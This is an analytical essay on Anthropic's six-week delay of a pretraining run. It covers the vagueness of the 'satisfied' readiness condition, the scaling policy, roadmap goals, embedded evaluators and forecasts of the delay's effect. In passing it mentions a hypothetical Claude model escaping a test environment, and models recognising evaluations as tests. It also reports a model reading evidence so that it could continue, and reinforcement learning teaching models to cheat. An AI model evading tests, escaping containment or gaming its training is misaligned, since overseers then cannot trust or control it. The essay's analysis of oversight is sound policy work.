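If AI keeps accelerating its own development, each of the next few models could arrive faster than the last. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of their scenario, *AI 2027*. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. On that forecast, the delayed model or one soon after it could be capable of replacing them.

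### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who oversees its scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

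Readers can examine the benchmark trend but not the evidence that led most of METR's team to estimate roughly a doubling. The trend is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. According to Cotra, the reasons for attributing the current pace mainly to AI are also missing. The unseen evidence may not be decisive, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

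Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private about the speedup from AI. According to Brinsa, it put the speedup at less than double in its published August Risk Report, but conceded in the confidential version, which METR read, that it might already be more. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap by testing public models. A METR study from 20 November 2026 found that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

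METR's estimate applies to tasks that people can specify clearly and grade. Breaking into a computer is such a task, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Recognizing that one isn't allowed to be there is much harder to grade. So the faster pace probably applies more to dangerous capabilities than to good behavior. AI also speeds up some safety work, including fixing alignment failures that researchers can score, but it can do less to speed up building a restricted cluster. Even at 1.3 times the old pace, safeguards adequate for one model would become inadequate sooner than before.

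## What being ready in January would mean

In January Anthropic has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start the run. Amodei said the company will wait longer if it isn't "satisfied" with its progress on safety and security.

A complete condition would have four parts: a standard for the safeguards, a way to measure them against it, someone to judge the result, and a consequence if they fall short. Amodei was clear only about the consequence, a longer delay, but he didn't say how long an extension would last, when the next decision would be made or whether the number of extensions was limited. He identified the judge only as "we" and the standard only as "higher" than what Anthropic had in the autumn, and the announcement gives no way to measure the safeguards.

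Anthropic can write a much tighter condition than this. In May, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals, included the aim of building a largely automated system for attacking Anthropic's own misuse safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the system had to outperform the hundreds of people in Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find flaws. In October Anthropic reported that it had finished early. It compared the system with the best human attack on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other, and it took a day or two where the bounty had taken weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but readers can disagree because they know the goal and what Anthropic measured.

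### Three ways to read "satisfied"

Amodei wrote that the next generation of models would "require a higher standard", which suggests a fixed bar that Anthropic chose in advance. But the extension depends on "progress", so perhaps the company only has to improve enough after November, whatever level it reaches. The condition may also simply be management's judgment, since people can be satisfied for many reasons. These readings would lead to different decisions in cases that could easily arise.

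| Case | Fixed bar | Enough improvement since November | Management's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security is ready but alignment tests are ambiguous | Depends on who has the burden of proof | Probably start | Could go either way |
| A rival releases a stronger model in December | No reason to start early | No reason to start early | Strong pressure to start |
| A new incident occurs in the last week | Wait, if the bar covers incidents | Probably start | Probably wait |

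Suppose outside experts have attacked the restricted cluster and failed to breach it. In simulations, the newest Claude model does serious harm half as often as it did in November, but it also recognizes more of the simulations as tests. Anthropic can start the run if it only has to find no clear sign of failure, but it has to wait if it must show that the model's alignment has improved, because these results don't show that. The company needs to choose between these rules before a fixed threshold can help it decide.

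If improvement is enough, the security work alone might justify a start, because Amodei mentioned "safety and security progress" together and didn't say that each must pass. Management might also reasonably go ahead because most alignment training comes after pretraining, and the doubt might be resolved by then. But Anthropic should then say that it is setting aside one of its two main reasons for the delay.

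A rival's stronger model wouldn't make Anthropic's weights safer or Claude better behaved. It might make the weights less safe, if thieves used it to break in. Management would still feel pressure to keep up. CyberScoop took Amodei's essay to suggest that Anthropic won't stand by while competitors pass it. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks the company is calling for all frontier labs, including itself, to slow down, but won't stop alone unless it thinks disaster is otherwise inevitable.

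There is a respectable argument for this position, but it is about the race and has no bearing on whether Anthropic is ready. If a less careful company is going to have the strongest model anyway, Anthropic's delay protects the public less and reduces Anthropic's influence more.

Judgment works best when something unexpected happens. Suppose a Claude model escapes from a test environment on 28 December by a route that no test covered. Anthropic would still have made plenty of progress since November. It might even have met a fixed bar already, in which case the incident would show that the tests behind the bar were poor. A sensible manager would wait, probably for more than a week. In the summer, about seven weeks passed between Anthropic's first search for break-ins and the experiments that overturned its early explanation. A good fixed bar would therefore include a rule for incidents, such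 as not starting pretraining until the company has replayed any serious incident and tested its explanation of what happened.

Amodei probably meant that Anthropic will be ready when its management judges that it is. Anthropic may have an internal list of requirements, but he announced none, and the word "satisfied" leaves room to waive them. The main drawback of this standard is that outsiders couldn't tell whether a run started because the safeguards were good or because a rival was ahead.

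### What the scaling policy requires

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the obvious place to look for a standard. Version 3.4 was in force in August 2026, when Anthropic published its latest Risk Report. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the thresholds at which it requires stronger safeguards cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains such as AI.

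The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it explains whether it will continue developing and deploying AI given the risks. The report goes to Anthropic's board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and will eventually appoint a majority of its directors.

The Transparency Hub's summary doesn't include a test that Anthropic must pass before it starts pretraining. Risk Reports come closest, but the company publishes them on a schedule that doesn't depend on what it is training. The last one came out in mid-August, so the next is due by mid-February, which could be weeks after pretraining begins.

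The policy also depends heavily on trusting Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and he found little in it that would bind the company in practice. He thought the most important commitments were the Risk Reports, the roadmap, and the points at which the chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each veto a big advance in capabilities. If the delayed model counts as a big advance, each of them could veto going ahead in January, including some outside management. Amodei didn't mention this procedure in the passage announcing the delay.

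In an appendix to version 3, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances when it has a lead over its competitors. If a rival released a stronger model in December, Anthropic might lose that lead and, with it, the obligation to wait.

### The dated goals in the roadmap

The roadmap is more concrete than the RSP. Anthropic last revised it on 19 October, six weeks before Amodei announced the delay. Four of its goals concern weight security or alignment.

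| Goal | Due | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Leveling up across the board": a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, and extended to cover data centers' physical security |
| "Moonshot" security research, first phase | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | "Broadly achieved", as prototypes |
| "Eyes on everything": central records of AI development, which AI searches for threats | 1 January 2027 | Open |
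| "Upholding Claude's Constitution": alignment checks | 1 October 2026 | Retired, with no dated replacement |

The main security goal isn't due until July, so it can't be the standard for being ready in January unless Anthropic is far ahead of schedule. Every full-time employee can read the complete roadmap, but the public sees only a redacted version, which makes staff much better able to tell whether the security work is on track.

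Anthropic seems to have made real progress on isolation. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, measured how much this slowed the work, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It hadn't given physical security the same attention. The restricted clusters Amodei described in November look like the next step.

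"Eyes on everything" is the only one of the four with a deadline that fits the delay. Anthropic wants complete records of its critical development work so that it can detect tampering with training and suspicious behavior by employees or AI models. Such records would be a sensible part of a readiness test, because a company can't rule out sabotage without being able to reconstruct who changed what during a run. But keeping them is a form of monitoring and doesn't make a model better aligned.

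The roadmap is little help in working out what "ready" would mean for alignment. The old goal committed Anthropic to keeping its public constitution up to date, checking its training data against it, and running regular alignment assessments. Anthropic also planned to check its assessment methods on deliberately misaligned models. In October it reported that it had done most of this, though it had tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its post-training data and rewards, because those checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed.

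Anthropic then retired the goal while it reflected on "which goals are most effective for alignment". For now, it promised only to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

When Anthropic decided that its next model needed a higher standard of alignment, it may not have had any public alignment goal with a deadline. It had done most of what it planned, and within weeks its chief executive was saying that its alignment wasn't good enough for the next generation of models. This shows that a list of completed activities is a poor standard, and a company that completes its list and still sees its models misbehave has good reason to look for better goals.

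Anthropic "hope[s] and expect[s]" to meet its targets on time or early, but it reserves the right to change them. It also writes that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, because attackers adapt. The most it could honestly require, then, is that a realistic attack had failed recently, which wouldn't guarantee that a given thief would fail.

### The securities filing of 10 November

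On 10 November Anthropic disclosed, in an amended securities filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the RSP's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold covers speedups the company expects as well as those it has observed. Anthropic based its finding on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

As Anthropic describes the RSP, meeting the threshold means that the company should add safeguards and use a Risk Report to justify any decision to continue, though training doesn't stop automatically. Meeting it also makes the roadmap more urgent. Anthropic wrote in the roadmap that its AI might fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. By then it expected to have achieved most of its goals, including "eyes on everything", automated investigations of attacks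 and systematic alignment audits. The main security goal isn't due until July, so such a model could easily arrive before the defenses Anthropic wants around it.

The filing may explain what raised the standard for the next model. It came 20 days before Amodei's essay and, like the delay, concerned models that don't exist yet. But Amodei mentioned neither the threshold nor the RSP when he announced the delay, so the connection is a guess.

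### Who could check

Anthropic now has some of the embedded evaluators that Amodei called for in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment.

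Embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds them, and talk to staff. Anthropic wants them to verify that it is keeping its safety commitments. They could probably find out why the run started in January, but they would need a written commitment to compare the reason with. Anthropic has said that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility, and it hasn't announced that any evaluator can hold back a run.

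METR will publish its findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto them, but EconoTimes noted that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive material. Under the terms of METR's November review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

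The evaluators differ in how independent they are. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, although Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for it. Anthropic does pay Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, which gives Accenture a large stake in keeping Anthropic as a partner. No agreed standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

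METR has already shown why access matters. Only the private version of the August Risk Report gave Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup from AI, which was just under two. The public claim of less than double was perhaps true, but it hid how close the company was to the twofold threshold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

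If Anthropic says in January that it is satisfied with its progress, but one of the underlying results is borderline, the statement could mislead in the same way. METR published its criticism 12 weeks after the August report. If a correction took that long again, it would arrive in April, when the run might be largely finished.

Employees could object sooner. Jacob Young, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, expected someone to blow the whistle if Anthropic used the delay as cover for racing ahead. Staff can report violations of the RSP through an anonymous channel. But starting the run with mediocre safeguards might not violate any written rule, so an employee who objected could have trouble showing that the company had broken its word.

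Anthropic could set a condition that outsiders could check without learning its secrets. For security, it could put a dummy file the size of its weights on the new cluster, give an outside team an ordinary employee's login and four weeks, and require that the team fail to get the file out. For alignment, it could run its newest model 3,000 times on tasks with no legitimate solution and require that no run end in serious harm. If the runs were independent, a clean result would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of serious harm on those tasks was below about one in 1,000. METR would confirm both results. If either test failed, Anthropic would postpone pretraining by four weeks and then repeat the test.

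These numbers are invented. The alignment test can only cover a model that already exists, so Anthropic would have to test the new one separately after training. But everyone would know in January whether the company had passed.

### Anthropic as its own judge

Anthropic sets the standard, runs most of the tests and makes the decision, and it stands to earn a great deal from the model. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as conceding that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He reasoned that a single careless company could endanger the public even if Anthropic and most of its competitors were perfectly safe.

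That reason leaves out the possibility that Anthropic misjudges itself. In September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be policing itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A sincere manager can still find ambiguous evidence reassuring when a lot of money depends on it. Anthropic faulted Mythos 5 for interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and companies do this too.

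Amodei's legislative proposals would deal with both problems. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment whenever they began training a new frontier model, and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. CyberScoop reported that Amodei considered slowing AI either by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research or by blocking the training and deployment of new models until their safeguards catch up. He preferred the second option because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. He suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was warranted.

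This would add an outside judge and a legally enforceable consequence. Somebody would still have to define the capability thresholds and decide which safety improvements were enough to match them.

Amodei also wanted any government decision to block a model to follow a well-defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". His own condition for January doesn't meet that requirement. Anthropic could fix this without waiting for Congress. Amodei described its voluntary measures as first steps he hoped to formalize over time, and an obvious next step would be to publish a risk assessment when the January run starts. The roadmap also commits Anthropic to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, or explain why not. If the framework contains thresholds, Anthropic could apply them to its own model first.

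Some critics would object even to a clear standard with an outside judge, because they expect Anthropic to set the bar too low. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the company's idea of best practice "still woefully inadequate". He agrees that good operational practice solves most problems with today's systems but doesn't accept that good practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Nolan reported that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A better readiness condition wouldn't settle this dispute, but it would let critics argue about a particular number.

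### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could go beyond one only after showing it had adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

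Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Perplexity falls during pretraining. Engineers can calculate it for every checkpoint, so they could stop a run when it reached the agreed limit, whereas Amodei's condition applies only to the start of a run.

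Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

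OpenAI's proposal is more precise about capability than Anthropic's condition, but "adequate safeguards" is about as vague as "satisfied". Its main advantage is that a limit stays in place until a company shows that its safeguards are good enough, so a company with ambiguous alignment test results would have to wait. The limits would also apply to every company that agreed to them, so a rival that complied couldn't release a stronger model in December without first showing adequate safeguards. Anthropic's delay applies only to Anthropic, and pretraining will go ahead in January unless the company decides it isn't satisfied.

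## Whether the delay achieves what the reasons promise

Anthropic's sincerity about its reasons does not determine how much good the delay does. The delay could help even if Anthropic wanted it partly for show, so the motives and the effects need separate evidence.

### Less flattering explanations

The LessWrong commenter Archimedes suspected that the delay was part of a natural development cycle and that Anthropic might be "safety-washing", or presenting an ordinary business decision as a safety measure. Companies don't pretrain frontier models back to back. Between runs, engineers prepare data, try new methods on small models and post-train the model they have just pretrained.

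New evidence soon supported part of the guess. On 4 December, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time (lower is better). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, identified three unreleased models on the charts, dated August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on general capability. So Anthropic did have a strong new model when the next run was due to start.

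The same dates also give Amodei some support. The three models are only a month or two apart, so a January start departs from the company's recent pace, which another run starting in November would have matched. But three dates are weak evidence, and they may not mark the end of pretraining.

On another theory, Anthropic did postpone the run but lost little, because it could use the chips for reinforcement learning on models it already had. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. But a company that sincerely wanted time for security would also try to keep expensive hardware busy.

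The remaining suspicion is that Anthropic delayed pretraining for political effect. Heather A. Cam, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, noted that the six weeks end close to when the new Congress is seated, and feared a "fake out". Lotz also pointed to the coming shift of power in Washington and to growing calls for restrictions on AI. Holding back his own model makes Amodei a more persuasive advocate for his own bill. Influencing legislators was an open aim of the announcement, since he presented the voluntary measures as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles".

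Investors may have been an audience too. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, wrote in *AI* that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their offering price of $83 the week before, and rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on the day the essay appeared. But delaying the next product would be an odd way to support a share price, and the essay contained plenty of other news, so one morning's trading is very weak evidence of what Amodei intended.

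### Why an outright sham is unlikely

The transfer of more than 100 technical employees is hard to explain if this is a normal gap between training runs, because the pretraining team would then be busy preparing the next run. Anthropic can still move them back. It made similar transfers in the summer. According to Axios, product teams stopped developing new features, pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security, and each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria". If the new transfers come with similar criteria, they are a more serious commitment than a temporary loan of staff.

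Afterimage, a third LessWrong commenter, also argued that faking a pause now would throw away Anthropic's reputation for very minor gains, and expected Amodei to cheat on safety only within a few months of superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, this reassurance may not last much longer than the delay.

Amodei cites Anthropic's record, writing that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed. In his view, Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances that outsiders can't see leave it no choice.

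The risk of exposure is the best protection against an outright lie about the delay. A frontier run uses a huge cluster and many people, and six METR employees now work inside the company. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They don't all work at Anthropic, but many insiders evidently care whether a claim to be slowing down is true.

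Karpf doubts that evaluators would be much of a check. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires banks to admit them, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators in. If the evaluators earn a fraction of what Anthropic's engineers earn, he expects them to end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. This is a good objection to relying on evaluators for a delicate judgment, such as whether a model is aligned enough, but it matters less when they are checking a plain fact, such as whether a giant training run secretly began in November.

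Neither evaluators nor employees could expose a mixed motive, because enjoying good publicity breaks no rule.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A schedule or cluster reservation dated before the decision would nearly settle whether Anthropic postponed a run it had actually planned. METR could confirm that such a record exists without publishing it.

To test the theory about chips, readers would need to know how much of the freed capacity went to alignment experiments and how much to improving other models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, including how a company allocates its computing power, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. The company could show how it used the freed capacity by publishing the same figures for November to January.

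People would argue about which work counts as capabilities work, because reinforcement learning can make a model safer and more capable at once. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let a company avoid restrictions by relabeling what it does. By that principle, general post-training of new models should probably count as capabilities work even when it includes some alignment training.

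It would also help to know where the transferred staff are working in March and what Anthropic does in January. If Anthropic extended the delay while a rival took the lead, it would be hard to argue that the delay was just for show. If it started pretraining on the first possible day and published no results, none of the explanations could be ruled out.

For now, the most likely account is that Anthropic postponed a planned run largely for the reasons Amodei gave, while also welcoming the political benefit and finding other uses for the chips. The staff transfers and the risk of exposure make it implausible that the delay was a complete sham, but no public evidence shows how much Anthropic gave up.

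### How six weeks becomes two or three days

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland, who wrote up the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low.

In the project's model, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Postponing one run doesn't stop this loop. Anthropic's researchers keep testing methods on smaller models, with help from the best AI they already have, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find in the meantime. They mainly lose about six weeks of the extra help the new model would have given them.

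A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Lifland and colleagues take METR's assessment to mean that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would be. If this speedup built up over a year, it would have grown by about 6 percent every six weeks (1.7^(6/52) ≈ 1.06), so a company whose AI is six weeks out of date would do research about 6 percent more slowly. Over 42 days, it would lose about 2.4 days of research (42 − 42/1.06).

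The project's model is far more detailed, so the match doesn't confirm it. But the calculation shows why the answer is a matter of days and what would change it. If the delayed model could speed up research by 25 percent, Anthropic would lose more than eight days.

The 14-day wait is shorter than the pretraining delay but has a larger effect, because it recurs. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the project's model, in which a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. There too, the effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly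 behind the new one.

Amodei was talking about a different quantity, Anthropic's position among US rivals that are only months apart. Suppose Anthropic would have finished its next model on 1 March, ten weeks before a rival finished a comparable one. With the delay it finishes on 12 April, and its lead falls to four weeks. A far more dangerous model that was due on 1 October could arrive on 4 October, because the research behind it never stopped. Both descriptions are correct in this example, since Anthropic loses more than half its lead on the first model and almost nothing on the later one.

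This weakens the argument that the delay must be sincere because Anthropic sacrifices so much by it. If the forecasters are right, Anthropic risks losing customers for a few weeks but loses little ground in developing the most powerful AI. Amodei apparently expects a more lasting loss, since he wrote that continued research would make up for "far from all" of the delay. If another company reaches dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay won't postpone them.

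### Why research at smaller scale matters so much

Kaplan's post supports the forecasters' view that one postponed run matters less than the research around it. He wrote that the growth in capabilities in recent years has come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for designing and training models. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had usually assumed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish added that as AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs don't get much larger.

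This has limits. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable, the strongest models Anthropic sells, to have used more than 10^26 operations.

Some methods also show their value only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient in one of 10^25. Researchers could easily dismiss such a method after a small test, so a company that postpones its largest run also postpones some discoveries. Davidson thinks this is probably a minor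 drag on AI's acceleration of its own development. This effect is a reason to estimate the delay at somewhat more than two or three days, but not close to six weeks.

Kaplan warned that limits on pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, and the delay at his own company, Anthropic, could have that effect. Lorica notes that labs could also use the time to find better training methods, and Anthropic could do both between November and January. Anthropic has moved reinforcement learning staff to safety work, which makes a shift towards reinforcement learning less likely. But if the freed chips went mainly to reinforcement learning, the delay could lead to more of the kind of training that has already taught some models to cheat.

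### Time for safeguards

The delay can be worthwhile even if it barely slows capabilities. In September Amodei wrote of making "wise use of the time we gain", and the delay's value then depends on how much work the company finishes before it needs that work for the new model.

Finishing the defenses before the run starts improves security even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day either way. One hundred extra employees working for six weeks also add 600 weeks of work, or more than 11 years of one person's time, though some will need part of that to learn the job.

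The delay helps alignment less. Researchers need to find out how to make good behavior carry over to new situations before AI becomes much more dangerous, and six weeks is probably too short for that. If the delay postpones that danger by only two or three days, they gain only two or three days to solve the problem.

Amodei had a much longer slowdown in mind. Gould and Bostock quote his September remark that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The delay is six weeks, and they don't think his November proposals would add up to a year either.

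### Whether Anthropic's standard is high enough

The usefulness of time for safeguards depends on the standard Anthropic is trying to reach. Mowshowitz thinks this standard is far too low for superintelligence. He also objects to the strategy behind it, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company's success leads its rivals to raise their standards. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it.

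Amodei admits this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and the other towards superintelligence. That is a poor trade if even the best practices are inadequate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and probably an agreement with China.

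The best reply compares Anthropic with whoever would replace it. RogerDearnaley, the commenter who defended the company's refusal to stop alone, offered illustrative odds. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic dropping out makes disaster more likely. On this reasoning, a better standard is worth having even if it still leaves an appalling 20 percent chance of disaster.

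The answer depends on those odds and on whether rivals would carry on regardless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects the bargain altogether. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He estimates that a 14-day wait repeated over six generations of Claude would gain at most 84 days.

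The two sides disagree partly about whether safety comes in degrees. Anthropic's higher standard helps if each improvement in care lowers the risk a little, but a slightly better standard achieves very little if superintelligence is safe only above a level of understanding that nobody is close to.

If anything, Mowshowitz's criticism supports a longer delay, particularly since Amodei concedes that a company can still influence its rivals from second place. It gives no reason to think Anthropic should have started in November.

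### Whether Anthropic should be setting the pace

Karpf was responding to Amodei's first essay, in September, but his argument applies just as well to the delay. He grants that Amodei is sincere but thinks commercial ambition comes first, noting that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He would prefer government enforcement, and cites the argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already do much more.

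In practice, a training run has to start on some date, and until a law sets that date, the company picks it. If Anthropic had declined to set its own pace, it would have started in November. The delay also hurts Anthropic, at least in the short term, so it doesn't fit the claim that everything Amodei proposes benefits the company.

Amodei's November essay also asks for much more than self-regulation. He would give the government power to block dangerous models, let states pass stricter laws, and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Lifland supports the power to block, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees about the states and liability. Karpf's doubts about embedded evaluators have less force if the law requires companies to let the evaluators in, as Amodei now proposes.

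None of this is law yet, so Karpf is still right that Anthropic can abandon the delay whenever it likes. His prediction is fairly easy to test. If a rival has pulled ahead by January and Anthropic's alignment results are ambiguous, he would expect pretraining to start anyway.
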